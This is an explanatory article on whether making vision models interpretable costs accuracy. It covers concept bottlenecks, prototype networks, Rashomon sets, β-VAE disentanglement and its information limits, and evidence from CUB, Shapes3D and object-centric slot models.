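# The accuracy–interpretability trade-off in vision models, and how much transparency is needed

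## What is the accuracy–interpretability trade-off, and why might there be one?

The accuracy–interpretability trade-off is the supposed tendency of machine learning models that people can understand to predict less accurately than models they cannot. The vision models discussed here take an image and predict a label for it, such as the species of a bird or the type of a skin lesion. The most accurate are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts a network's settings, called weights, until its outputs match known answers. Anyone with access to a network can look at its weights, but will learn very little from them about how it works. AlexNet, an early network for sorting photographs, has more than 60 million weights.

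In 2016 David Gunning, a program manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, drew the trade-off as a chart, with deep networks at the accurate but obscure end and decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple tests, at the other. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* printed the chart and gave the usual reason for believing in the trade-off, which is that requiring interpretability adds a constraint to a model that could otherwise be fitted to its inputs and outputs alone, and constraints may reduce accuracy. But the chart compared whole families of methods, which differ in many ways besides interpretability, so it doesn't show how a network's accuracy changes when its designers make it interpretable and change nothing else.

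Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, define an interpretable model in just these terms, as one that obeys constraints which make the model, its predictions or its data easier for people to understand. The constraints differ from field to field. Training then means minimising

average error on the data + C × (penalty for being hard to interpret),

possibly with some hard rules on top. The constant C sets how much accuracy the designer would give up for readability. Its presence in the formula concedes that a price is possible. Rudin and colleagues dispute that there is usually one to pay.

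### One photograph, from pixels to species

A 224-by-224-pixel photograph of an indigo bunting, a small blue songbird, is a list of 150,528 numbers, with three colour values per pixel. The backbone, the part of a vision model that does most of the computing, turns this into a much shorter list called the representation. In ResNet-50, for years a standard backbone, the representation has 2,048 numbers. The last step, the classifier, predicts the species using only the representation. In the simplest case, the classifier is linear. For each species, it multiplies each of the 2,048 numbers by a weight and adds up the products, then predicts the species with the highest total.

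Training rewards only correct answers, so coordinate 731 need not represent any single concept. It can mix blue plumage, thin twigs and a blurred green background if that mixture improves the model's answers.

Much of the evidence on the trade-off comes from two collections of photographs. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, from dog breeds to kitchen equipment. Caltech-UCSD Birds, or CUB, is far smaller, with 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, but its annotations are more detailed. For each photograph, one paid annotator marked 312 visual attributes as present or absent and recorded how certain each judgement was. CUB also gives the positions of 15 body parts. Most work on readable models uses a reduced version with 112 attributes, in which every photograph of a species has the same answers, decided by a majority vote among the annotations. *Auditing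 Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) describes this version in detail.

To find out what a representation contains, researchers freeze the backbone and train only a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on top of it. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) traces the method to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who used it in 2016 to see how the separation between classes develops across a network's layers. Researchers now commonly use linear probes to compare backbones, usually on ImageNet, and treat higher probe accuracy as a sign of a better representation.

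A post-hoc explanation describes why a model gave an answer, such as "indigo bunting", without changing the model. For images this is often a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that influenced the prediction. Rudin and colleagues compare it to an estate agent who tells a client that the price of a house comes from the roof and the back yard, but not how. They also point out that a post-hoc explanation has to be imperfect, because a perfect one could replace the model. A model that is readable by design needs no separate explanation, since a person can follow at least some of the steps by which it reaches its answer. The trade-off concerns only readability by design, because a post-hoc explanation doesn't change the predictions and so doesn't reduce accuracy, though it may be wrong about the model.

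Designers have several kinds of structure to choose from, and they can combine them:

- In a disentangled representation each factor of variation, such as the bird's colour or its position in the frame, has its own coordinate or few coordinates.
- A concept bottleneck model first scores properties that a person can name and check, such as "blue crown" or "curved beak", and then predicts the species from those scores alone.
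- A prototype model compares parts of the photograph with stored examples. ProtoPNet, which Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, take as their starting point, finds for each prototype the most similar place in the image and derives class probabilities from the similarities.
- A local model gathers its evidence from one small patch at a time. In the backbone BagNet-33, for instance, every feature depends on a patch of 33 by 33 pixels and on nothing outside it.
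- A sparse model lets only a few features contribute to each prediction. One tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a representation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set.

Some methods can be either post-hoc tools or design constraints. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann et al., 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on concept bottleneck models, classes sparse autoencoders as post-hoc tools because researchers usually apply them to a finished network. But the same autoencoder becomes a constraint when a classifier has to work from its few active features. Constrained designs also leave much of the model unreadable. In a concept bottleneck, a person can follow the step from "blue crown" to "indigo bunting", but an ordinary deep network still handles the step from pixels to "blue crown". Knab and colleagues call this selective interpretability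 and consider full interpretability for images often impractical.

### Less accurate than what?

The size of the trade-off is a baseline model's accuracy minus the interpretable model's accuracy, so it depends on the baseline. In an invented example, a concept bottleneck on a ResNet-50 identifies 74% of birds correctly, and a linear probe on the same frozen ResNet-50 identifies 76%. The best existing bird classifier, which has a larger backbone and far more training data, identifies 92%. The trade-off is 2 points if the baseline is the linear probe and 18 points if it is the best classifier.

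The 2-point difference measures the effect of the constraint alone. The 18-point difference measures how much accuracy a bird survey would lose today by adopting the interpretable model. That is relevant to the survey, but most of the difference comes from the backbone and the data, and some of it might disappear if someone built a bottleneck on the larger backbone. The narrower comparison is called the accuracy gap. It is the accuracy of an unconstrained predictor minus that of the interpretable model, on the same backbone and data. A negative gap means that the interpretable model did better.

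Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, compare their concept models with a linear probe on the same backbone. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) likewise uses the same protocol to test an eight-number bottleneck for grading pain in sheep's faces and an unconstrained encoder. Chance-corrected agreement with the annotations was 0.524 for the bottleneck and 0.609 for the encoder. Matching the set-up matters because small differences in it affect the result. Saralajew and colleagues ran some of their models on photographs cropped to the bird and others on full photographs, with different backbones, so they decline to compare the raw size of certain effects between them.

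However, a linear probe is a weak baseline. Retraining the whole backbone on bird images would often give higher accuracy, so an interpretable model that matches the probe may still be less accurate than the same architecture could be.

### Reasons to expect a cost

Write F for the set of all functions that a given network could compute, and G for the readable ones among them. Every member of G is also a member of F, so the best fit to the training data in F is at least as good as the best fit in G:

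min over F of the training error ≤ min over G of the training error.

This is indisputable, but it is narrower than it seems. It applies to the training data, whereas accuracy usually means accuracy on new photographs. It also compares the best models in each set, while real training procedures find good models but aren't guaranteed to find the best.

Information theory gives a related argument that applies to new photographs too. Let Y be the species, Z the representation and C the concept scores that the model computes from Z. The mutual information I(Z;Y) is the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces the uncertainty about Y. Because the model computes C from Z and from nothing else, C can hold no information about the species that Z lacks:

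I(C;Y) ≤ I(Z;Y).

The two sides are equal exactly when Z provides no information about the species beyond what C provides. Knab and colleagues put this condition at the core of the trade-off. A concept bottleneck assumes that the concepts capture everything in the image that is relevant to the label. If the concepts omit information needed for the task, either the model performs worse than an unconstrained one or the missing information passes through the bottleneck in a way that the concept names don't describe. A designer can recover the accuracy by adding concepts or using a more complicated predictor after them, but both make the model harder to interpret.

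A model can lose information without losing accuracy. If the concepts reduce its confidence in "indigo bunting" from 99% to 90%, some information has been lost, but its answer is still "indigo bunting". Accuracy falls only when the loss changes which species the model ranks first.

A worked example shows when that happens. Suppose that the 200 species are equally common, that every concept is a plain yes or no, and that the model gets every concept right. Each species then has a fixed list of answers, its concept vector. Suppose also that some species share a vector, so that there are only 120 distinct ones. The predictor can name only one species for each vector, so it will be right on every photograph of that species and wrong on every photograph of the others with the same vector. It can therefore be right about at most 120 species, which limits its accuracy to 120/200 = 60%. A better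 predictor cannot raise this limit, because it would still receive the same vector for species that share one.

Accuracy cannot exceed 60% however the 200 species share the 120 vectors, but the amount of information the concepts provide depends on how they are shared. Telling 200 equally common species apart takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. If 80 of the vectors each belong to two species and the other 40 to one species each, the concepts provide 6.8 of those bits. If 119 species each have their own vector and the other 81 share one, the concepts provide only 5.1. So bits of information do not convert directly into percentage points of accuracy.

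In principle, CUB does not have this problem. In the reduced version, each species has a unique concept vector, so a model that predicted this vector perfectly could score 100%. But the vectors describe a typical member of each species, while a photograph shows one bird, whose tail may be hidden behind a branch. Saralajew and colleagues therefore used the annotators' records for each photograph, which agree with the species-level vectors on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. They trained three kinds of classifier (a linear one, a small neural network and an ensemble of decision trees) to name the species from these records alone. The best was right 37.5% of the time.

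The 37% figure suggests that 112 real concepts may contain limited information when someone annotates them from a real photograph. Saralajew and colleagues treat it as the middle of the range where one would expect a model's accuracy to fall if its scores carried only what the annotated concepts express. It is not a ceiling like the 60% in the example, because a single annotator makes mistakes and yes-or-no labels leave out differences of degree. For instance, a model may see that a crown is faintly blue when the form allows only "blue" or "not blue".

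A narrow bottleneck does not necessarily reduce accuracy. Eight yes/no concepts have 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations, enough to give each of 200 species its own, whereas seven have only 2⁷ = 128. Eight perfect concepts could therefore support 100% accuracy. They would be hard to find, because nothing about how birds evolved guarantees that they exist. Each would have to split the species roughly in half, differently from the other seven, and be something people can see in a photograph and name.

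A code this short also leaves little room for error. If the model scores each of eight concepts correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all eight right in only about 66% of photographs (0.95⁸), and a single error will often change the predicted species. A longer list with some redundancy can tolerate a few errors, but it gives a person more to read. How much accuracy a concept bottleneck loses therefore depends less on the number of concepts than on whether they separate the classes and whether the model can detect them reliably.

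### Reasons to expect none

Some structure is free, and the simplest case has a proof. Imagine a representation with two coordinates, neither of which means anything alone, because each is a mixture of the bird's blueness b and its size s:

z₁ = (b + s)/√2 and z₂ = (s − b)/√2.

Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives back b and s, one per coordinate. A classifier on the readable version might score a species as 3b + s. On the tangled version the score 2.83z₁ − 1.41z₂ is the same number for every photograph. In general, if a rotation R turns Z into RZ, a linear classifier with weights W can switch to the weights WRᵀ, and since RᵀR is the identity,

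(WRᵀ)(RZ) = WZ.

Rotating a model's features, and the weights of the linear classifier applied to them, leaves every score and prediction unchanged. But it can change how easily people can interpret the individual coordinates. Where a rotation is enough to make the features readable, the model can therefore be made more interpretable without losing accuracy.

The argument does not apply if the backbone has combined blueness and size in a way that no rotation can undo. It also depends on the classifier. A decision tree tests one coordinate at a time, and some linear classifiers are penalized for the number of coordinates they use. Both depend on the choice of axes, so rotation can help or hurt either of them.

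The same algebra creates what Tapli and colleagues call the linearity problem for concept models. Many recent concept bottlenecks compute their concept scores with one matrix and their labels from those scores with another. The two matrices multiply into one, so if the concept layer has enough independent scores to preserve the whole representation, the pair can reproduce any linear probe, whatever the concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues tested such a model with random strings of letters as its concepts, and then with terms from Roman law. It still classified more than 85% of images correctly on a 100-class portion of ImageNet. If a purely linear concept model matches its probe, that therefore shows only that its middle layer lost nothing, and the meanings of the concepts may have no bearing on its predictions.

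Constraints can also improve accuracy on new photographs by preventing overfitting, in which a model learns accidental patterns in its training data. The usual CUB split has 4,796 training photographs, about 24 per species. A linear classifier from 2,048 coordinates to 200 species has 409,600 weights, enough that it can easily learn that the buntings in this collection tend to sit on wire fences. A classifier that uses only 112 concept scores has 22,400 weights. The model must still learn to detect the concepts, but it has more examples of each, because every curved-beaked species helps it learn "curved beak". A model from the smaller set G may therefore fit the training data worse than one from F but classify new photographs more accurately. This benefit should shrink as data becomes plentiful, and a constraint that also discards useful evidence can easily reduce accuracy overall.

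### Many good models, some of them readable

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made the most influential case against the trade-off. She and her co-authors write that there is "no scientific evidence for a general tradeoff" between accuracy and interpretability. Part of their argument is that people who can read a model find and correct faults in the data and the objective, which makes the next version better.

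Nautilus describes a team in Pittsburgh that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were at risk of complications. The neural networks were the most accurate. But one of the less accurate methods produced rules that a person could read, and one rule would have sent patients with asthma home. Asthma patients had done well in the hospital's records because the hospital had always put them in intensive care. The networks had presumably learned the same pattern in a form nobody would have noticed, so using them to decide patients' care would have been dangerous even though they were more accurate on the records.

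The other part of the argument holds even for a fixed dataset, and it rests on an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman. In 2001 he pointed out that for many problems a great many different models predict almost equally well, and he named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. In the notation of *Can we Agree?* (2023), the Rashomon set of a class of models F, with best model f* and tolerance ε, is

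R(F, f*, ε) = { f in F such that L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε },

where L is the error. Rudin and colleagues reason that if this set is large and varied, some of its members are likely to be readable. A designer can then look for one of those, and has no need to take the first accurate model that training happens to produce and explain it afterwards.

For tabular data, where each column is a meaningful quantity such as age or number of previous strokes, the case against a trade-off is strong. Most methods perform about equally well there, and it is often hard to beat logistic regression. The best example is COMPAS, a proprietary formula that US courts use to predict reoffending. It can require more than 130 variables, yet it seems no more accurate than a small decision tree that uses a couple of them. Researchers who make this case concede that sparsity almost always reduces accuracy somewhat, especially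 in very small models, but they distinguish sparsity from readability.

The argument is somewhat weaker for images. In a table, the variables already mean something, so making a model readable is largely a matter of keeping it small and orderly. A pixel means nothing alone, so the model has to construct its own variables before anyone can read them, and deep networks do this very well. Donnelly and colleagues, including Rudin, grant that deep networks far outperform traditional interpretable models at image classification. Rudin and colleagues therefore use a different standard for images and ask for a network whose intermediate computations people can follow visually, such as a comparison with prototypes. They maintain that such networks already match opaque ones on the hardest vision benchmarks. Others working on such models disagree. Knab and colleagues describe a persistent trade-off,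 and Tapli and colleagues describe concept models that often fall short of their own probes.

The argument also has a gap, because a Rashomon set is defined relative to a class of models, and even a large one may contain no interpretable model. A billion near-optimal networks could all be hard to interpret in slightly different ways. Researchers can compute the set and check for decision trees, but not for deep networks, so the first attempts in vision started within a class of models that was already interpretable. Donnelly and colleagues fixed the backbone and prototypes of a trained prototype model and varied only the final layer, where the near-optimal settings form an ellipsoid that a computer can search quickly. On three datasets with six backbones each, they could then remove up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes while maintaining test accuracy.

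Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained ten concept models at once on a shared backbone and rewarded differences in their concept scores. On several datasets, including CUB, the models stayed within about 1.5 points of a reference model. On a set of animal photographs, five of them used noticeably different concepts to recognise beavers. One relied mostly on features beavers lack, such as stripes, while another gave weight to their gnawing teeth and small size.

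This is good evidence that many different readable vision models can be equally accurate, so a doctor or an ornithologist could pick the one whose reasons make sense. It does not show that readable models are as accurate as unconstrained ones, because both experiments compared readable models with each other. Feng and colleagues used a concept bottleneck as their reference model, and Donnelly and colleagues used a prototype model. Rudin's argument requires a readable model within ε of the best unconstrained one, and for images the evidence that one exists has to come from measured accuracy gaps. Someone also has to decide how large ε may be. On CUB's 5,794 test photographs, a tolerance of 1.5 points allows about 87 more misidentified birds.

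## Does disentangling a representation lower accuracy?

*Representation Learning* (2012), a review by Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues, recommended separating as many factors of variation as possible while discarding as little information as possible. If every factor could be separated with no information lost, disentangling should barely lower accuracy, because the classifier would receive the same information, better organized. The best-known method, the β-VAE, discards some information to separate the factors. This lowers accuracy if the classifier needed that information.

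### How a β-VAE separates factors

The β-VAE is a variant of the variational autoencoder, or VAE, which learns from images without labels. An encoder network reads an image x and produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate of the representation. The program then draws each coordinate at random from the normal distribution with that mean and deviation, which gives a noisy representation z. A decoder network tries to rebuild the image from z. Training adjusts both networks to maximise, on average over the images,

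E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The term E[log p(x|z)] is high when the decoder gives the original image a high probability. The KL divergence in the other term measures how far q(z|x), the distribution from which the program draws z for this image, is from the prior, p(z). The prior is a fixed distribution in which the coordinates are independent and each follows the standard normal curve. An ordinary VAE has β = 1, and a β-VAE has a larger β.

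For a single coordinate, the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1). This is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, but then the coordinate is pure noise and tells the decoder nothing. A useful coordinate has little noise and a mean that changes from image to image. If its values across the whole collection still have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, its average cost is ln(1/σ). A coordinate with σ = 0.1 therefore costs about 2.3 nats, and one with σ = 0.5 costs about 0.7. (A nat is a unit of information equal to 1.44 bits.)

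The KL term helps explain why the β-VAE often separates factors. Suppose the decoder needs a bird's blueness b to within about 0.1 but its size s only to within 0.5, because errors in blueness spoil more pixels. With one coordinate for each, the KL term is 2.3 + 0.7 = 3.0 nats. If the coordinates are instead the mixtures (b + s)/√2 and (s − b)/√2, the decoder has to combine both to recover b. It then picks up the noise from both, so each mixture needs σ = 0.1, and the KL term rises to 4.6 nats. A larger β gives this difference more weight. But if b and s need equal precision, the KL term is the same for mixed and separate coordinates, and the objective doesn't favor the more readable ones.

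The same pressure removes detail. Roughly, a β-VAE benefits from encoding one more nat about the image only if this raises the log-probability of the reconstruction by more than β nats. The brightness of the sky affects thousands of pixels, while the curve of a beak may affect thirty, so the beak is among the first things the model drops as β rises. Training uses no species labels, so it doesn't take into account that the beak may identify the species. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, saw this kind of loss even on very simple images. When they placed small geometric shapes on patches of Munch's painting *The Scream*, the VAEs' reconstructions lost the shapes.

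### What 4 nats can buy

The average of the KL term limits how much the representation can say about the image. Locatello and colleagues give the identity behind this, in which q(z) is the distribution of z over all images together:

average KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) = I(x;z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

A KL divergence is never negative, so the mutual information I(x;z) is at most the average KL. The representation can't know more about the species y than it knows about the photograph, so

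I(y;z) ≤ I(x;z) ≤ average KL.

Take a β-VAE whose KL averages 4 nats, and 200 equally common bird species. Identifying the species requires ln 200 ≈ 5.3 nats, so at least 1.3 nats of uncertainty remain after the classifier has seen z. Fano's inequality converts remaining uncertainty into a minimum error rate. In its simplified form, for K classes,

error ≥ (remaining uncertainty − ln 2) / ln K = (1.3 − 0.69) / 5.3 ≈ 11%.

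The full inequality, which has to be solved numerically, gives about 16%. No classifier on top of z can do better, however large it is or however many labels it has.

The real error would probably be much higher, because the calculation assumes that all 4 nats describe the species. If 2 of them describe the pose and the background, only 2 describe the species, and the error is at least 49%. Such a split is quite likely in a model trained to reconstruct images, because most pixels show the background.

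There are two qualifications. The limit applies to the noisy z, whereas researchers usually give the classifier the means μ, which can preserve small differences that the noise would have hidden. A classifier on the means may therefore beat the limit. Also, the budget comes from the β-VAE's particular penalty, and other methods penalise something else. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE add a penalty on the total correlation,

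KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁) · q(z₂) · … · q(z_d)),

which is zero when the coordinates are independent of each other, however much they reveal about the image. FactorVAE's designers argued that penalising I(x;z) was neither necessary nor desirable. So separation doesn't require a small budget in principle, at least when the factors themselves are independent.

### Why images alone do not determine the factors

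A more basic problem is that a method without labels may separate the wrong things. Locatello and colleagues proved that, for any continuous distribution of two or more independent factors z, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z but every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z.

The proof is easiest to picture with two independent standard normal factors. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud, and a 45-degree rotation leaves the cloud unchanged although each new axis mixes both factors. For other distributions, one can stretch each factor until it is normal, rotate, and then undo the stretching. A decoder that first reverses this transformation, f, will produce the same images with the same frequencies as the original decoder, so the training data stay the same, just as a classifier's predictions did under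 the rotations discussed earlier. A method trained only on images therefore cannot determine whether the true factors are z or f(z), and whichever it learns will be entangled with respect to the other.

The theorem covers arbitrary data and models, but real images have structure that a suitable method might exploit. The β-VAE, for example, is biased towards separating factors that need different precision, though the axes it prefers aren't guaranteed to be the ones a person would name. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat, 2019) makes a related argument about change. If an object steps through red, green and blue in one world and through red, blue and green in another, both worlds can yield the same still images, and only observations of the transitions distinguish them.

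However, Locatello (2021), in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, reports that labels for about 0.01% to 0.5% of the images were enough to train and identify disentangled models on seven datasets. In a collection of 100,000 images, that would be 10 to 500 labelled images.

### What 14,000 models showed

Locatello and colleagues also ran the largest test of whether disentangling helps in practice. They trained six methods at six penalty strengths on eight datasets, with 50 random starting points for each combination. This produced more than 14,000 models, each with 10 coordinates. An earlier version, *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), used about 12,000 models and seven datasets. The datasets were mostly simple drawings or renderings, such as flat white shapes in dSprites and a coloured object in a coloured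 room in Shapes3D. One dataset, MPI3D, consisted of real camera images, but only of a robot arm in a controlled setting.

Scoring the models requires a measure of disentanglement, and the several that exist define the term differently. A representation is modular if each coordinate depends on at most one factor, and compact if each factor affects only one coordinate. Three coordinates that describe only colour are modular but not compact. Compactness isn't always desirable. For instance, a single number on a line describes an object's rotation badly, because rotation returns to its starting point after 360 degrees. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues prove that a position on a flat surface whose edges wrap round needs four coordinates, rather than two, if movements are to act linearly on the representation.

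The mutual information gap (MIG) mainly measures compactness. For each factor, it subtracts the information in the second most informative coordinate from the information in the most informative one, then divides by the factor's total information. If colour has 2 bits of information and the top two coordinates contain 1.5 and 0.5 bits of it, the gap for colour is (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5. The DCI disentanglement score measures modularity. It trains decision trees to predict the factors and checks whether each coordinate is important for only one of them. Locatello and colleagues show two Shapes3D models that look about equally well separated to the eye. The first scored 0.66 on MIG and 0.77 on DCI, while the second scored 0.33 and 0.94, so the two measures rank the models in opposite orders.

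The classification task was to predict each factor, such as the object's colour or size, from the representation. On the variants of dSprites, and to some degree on Shapes3D, models that scored higher on nearly any measure of disentanglement tended to be more accurate. On other datasets, such as Cars3D, this link was weaker or absent. The results are some evidence that disentangling doesn't lower accuracy, but they are hard to interpret. Several of the scores depend on how well a coordinate predicts a factor, so a model that simply keeps more information about the factors may have both a higher score and higher accuracy. Every model was also a VAE, so the study doesn't show how their accuracy compares with that of an unconstrained predictor.

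Advocates of disentanglement had also expected it to let classifiers learn from fewer labels. To test this, Locatello and colleagues divided each model's accuracy with 100 labelled images by its accuracy with 10,000. They found no reliable relation between this ratio and disentanglement. The clearest exception was the Shapes3D dataset with boosted decision trees as the classifier. This makes sense because the choice of axes affects decision trees but not ordinary linear classifiers. *Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models* (2024) similarly argues that entangled representations can serve common tasks as well as disentangled ones if their directions remain orthogonal.

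Chance had a large influence on disentanglement scores. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation, method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random starting point accounted for the rest. Without labels, no one could tell which runs had succeeded. So the negative result on sample efficiency partly reflects the methods' frequent failure to disentangle, as Locatello and colleagues point out.

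Newer methods score better on the same kind of test. *Disentangling Disentangled Representations* (2024) introduced DyGA, a method based on diffusion models (image generators that work by removing noise step by step), and reported that it beat earlier methods with few labels on Shapes3D and on a toy version of MPI3D. In *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026), the new method's classifier kept 89.0% of its accuracy on Shapes3D when given 100 labels instead of 10,000, compared with 86.3% for DyGA. But these ratios can be high because accuracy is poor at both sample sizes, which is why some of the VAEs in the older study scored well. The comparison also included only disentangling methods, so again it doesn't show what an unconstrained model would have achieved.

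### A task where separation helps

*Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2019) tested a harder task and did find an advantage. The task uses puzzles similar to Raven's matrices, which appear in intelligence tests. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing. In each row, one to three factors stay constant. For example, the objects might all have the same colour while their positions and sizes vary. The model has to choose the missing picture from six candidates, five of which break the pattern.

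In one study, researchers trained 360 encoders with four kinds of disentangling method, froze them, and trained 3,600 reasoning networks on the resulting representations. Networks with more disentangled representations were clearly more accurate early in training, especially in the first 20,000 steps. By 100,000 steps, disentanglement no longer correlated strongly with accuracy, and the encoder's reconstruction error predicted accuracy better. This suggests that, with enough training, the amount of information in a representation matters more than how that information is arranged.

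The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest, because they gave the classifier different tasks. Reading off one factor is easy from almost any representation that contains it, but solving a puzzle requires the network to compare several pictures factor by factor. If colour has its own coordinate, the network can compare the colours of two objects by subtracting two numbers. If every coordinate mixes colour with position, a difference may come from either, so the network must first learn to separate them.

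The sample sizes also differed greatly. The advantage in Van Steenkiste's study appeared on a task hard enough that the "few-sample" regime extends to 640,000 puzzles (20,000 steps of 32 new puzzles each). Locatello and colleagues tested classifiers with as few as 10 labelled images.

Van Steenkiste and colleagues found that measures of modularity predicted early accuracy best. One of these, the FactorVAE score, holds one factor fixed, varies all the others, and checks which coordinate stays still. The puzzles require something similar. MIG, which mostly rewards compactness, predicted early accuracy less well, so a study that relied on MIG alone could have missed most of the effect.

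The puzzle experiment also included networks that learned directly from the images, with no pre-trained representation. These did worse on average, and some never beat random guessing. That makes the accuracy gap negative, but pre-training may explain the difference, because the disentangling encoders had already trained on many unlabelled pictures and these networks had not.

### When the factors are correlated

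All these datasets have independent factors by construction. In Shapes3D, a red object is as likely to be large as a blue one. In photographs, factors are usually correlated. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, give the example of body height and foot length. A VAE with independent coordinates for the two would generate tiny feet as often for tall people as for short ones, and so would describe the real population badly. They prove that when the true factors are correlated and the prior treats coordinates as independent, a model can match the data perfectly only if its representation is entangled.

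The same thing happened in their experiments with 4,260 models. In one, they correlated the size of an object in Shapes3D with the angle of view. Of 180 models, even the one with the best DCI score mixed the two factors in two coordinates. One coordinate encoded the usual combination of size and angle, and the other encoded smaller departures from it.

This kind of entanglement needn't lower accuracy while new images have the same correlations, but forcing the factors apart can. Suppose that in a collection of indigo bunting photographs, half the birds are blue, half are male, and 90% are either blue males or females that aren't blue. Knowing a bird's colour then provides 0.53 bits of information about its sex. If one coordinate records colour perfectly and another records sex perfectly, the two must share those 0.53 bits. A penalty that removes all shared information must therefore make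 at least one of them less accurate. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) found this loss of performance in experiments. It proposes penalising only the information that two parts of a representation still share once the value of the attribute is known. The resulting models performed better when the correlation changed between training and testing.

*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) redefines disentanglement for factors that depend on each other. A coordinate that records the shape of a banana inevitably carries some information about colour, because most bananas are yellow. The coordinate still counts as disentangled if it reveals nothing more about colour than the shape itself does, so a designer doesn't have to destroy useful information to get a good score.

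Other remedies keep the data and relax the assumption. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, require only that every combination of factor values be possible, not that all combinations be equally common. This improved disentanglement by more than 60% over earlier methods in some settings. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) introduced correlations between one, two or three pairs of factors in Shapes3D, and its method's DCI score fell only from 0.84 to about 0.80, less than the variation between runs. Träuble and colleagues could also use a few labels to repair entangled models after training, or prevent the problem by training on pairs of images in which only some factors change, such as neighbouring frames of a video. These methods separate the factors better, but most of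 the evidence is disentanglement scores on toy images, which don't show how accurately the models would classify anything in a photograph.

### Unseen combinations, and one slot per object

A disentangled representation ought to be most useful for new combinations of familiar features. A model that has seen red cubes and blue spheres should recognise a blue cube if it stores colour and shape separately. Träuble and colleagues found that their VAEs could still represent combinations missing from the correlated training data, but they judged this by inspecting examples.

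The best recent measurements concern a different kind of structure, which separates objects from each other. An object-centric model summarises an image in a small number of vectors called slots, ideally one for each object. The usual mechanism, Slot Attention, starts with a backbone's features for each patch of the image. It divides the patches among the slots, updates each slot from its share, and repeats both steps a few times. The model is trained so that a decoder can reconstruct the original features from the slots. A person can see which part of the image each slot covers, but the numbers inside a slot needn't have separate meanings.

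In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) compared slots with the backbone's full features in three kinds of computer-rendered scene. In one, CLEVRTex, each object has one of 192 combinations of shape, size and material. They reserved 20% of the combinations for testing and trained on all of the rest (easy), about half of them (medium) or about a quarter of them (hard). A transformer network then answered questions about the images, such as how many objects had a given property. The full representation from the backbone, DINOv2, had 256 vectors of 384 numbers. The slot version had 7 vectors of 256 numbers, making it about 55 times smaller.

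The table gives the accuracy gap between full features and slots on unseen combinations, in percentage points. Negative numbers favour slots.

| Scenes | Question-answering network | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex | small | −7.0 | −12.3 | −5.6 |
| CLEVRTex | large | +2.9 | −3.0 | −0.1 |
| Super-CLEVR | small | +0.3 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Super-CLEVR | large | +3.5 | +2.2 | −0.4 |
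| MOVi-C | small | −1.0 | −1.1 | −1.6 |
| MOVi-C | large | +0.8 | +0.4 | 0.0 |

With a small network, slots did better than the full features in eight of the nine comparisons. With a large network, the full features were up to 3.5 points better when the training data was varied, and the two were about equal when it had little variety. As in the puzzle results, structure helped most when data or computing power was scarce.

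The small size of the slot representation doesn't explain its success. When Kapl and colleagues compressed the features to seven vectors by simple clustering, accuracy on the easy version of CLEVRTex with the large network fell by 32.6 points, compared with 2.9 for slots. But unlike the clusters and the full features, the slot models had trained on unlabelled images from the same rendered scenes, and some of their lead with small networks may come from this extra training.

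Even a perfectly disentangled representation doesn't guarantee high accuracy on new combinations of properties. Kapl and colleagues also gave the question-answering network the true properties of every object, which amounts to such a representation. The network answered almost every question correctly when the combinations were familiar, but its accuracy on unseen combinations dropped notably as the training set became less varied. A network can learn that certain properties always occur together even if the representation it uses keeps them apart.

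### Photographs

There is much less evidence for ordinary photographs, partly because the standard measures of disentanglement need a complete list of the true factors of variation. Programmers know these factors for images they render, but nobody has a complete list for a photograph of, say, a bird in a hedge. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes that the strict definition of disentanglement often applies only to toy datasets with predefined factors.

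Slots avoid this requirement, and researchers use them on photographs. *Slot-RAE* (2026) extracts slots from the frozen features of a DINO backbone on COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and uses them to find objects without labels and to generate images. It reports strong results on both tasks, but these don't measure whether a classifier loses accuracy when it receives slots instead of the full features. Kapl and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which object-centric methods worked on simple synthetic scenes but did considerably worse on complex textures or real images.

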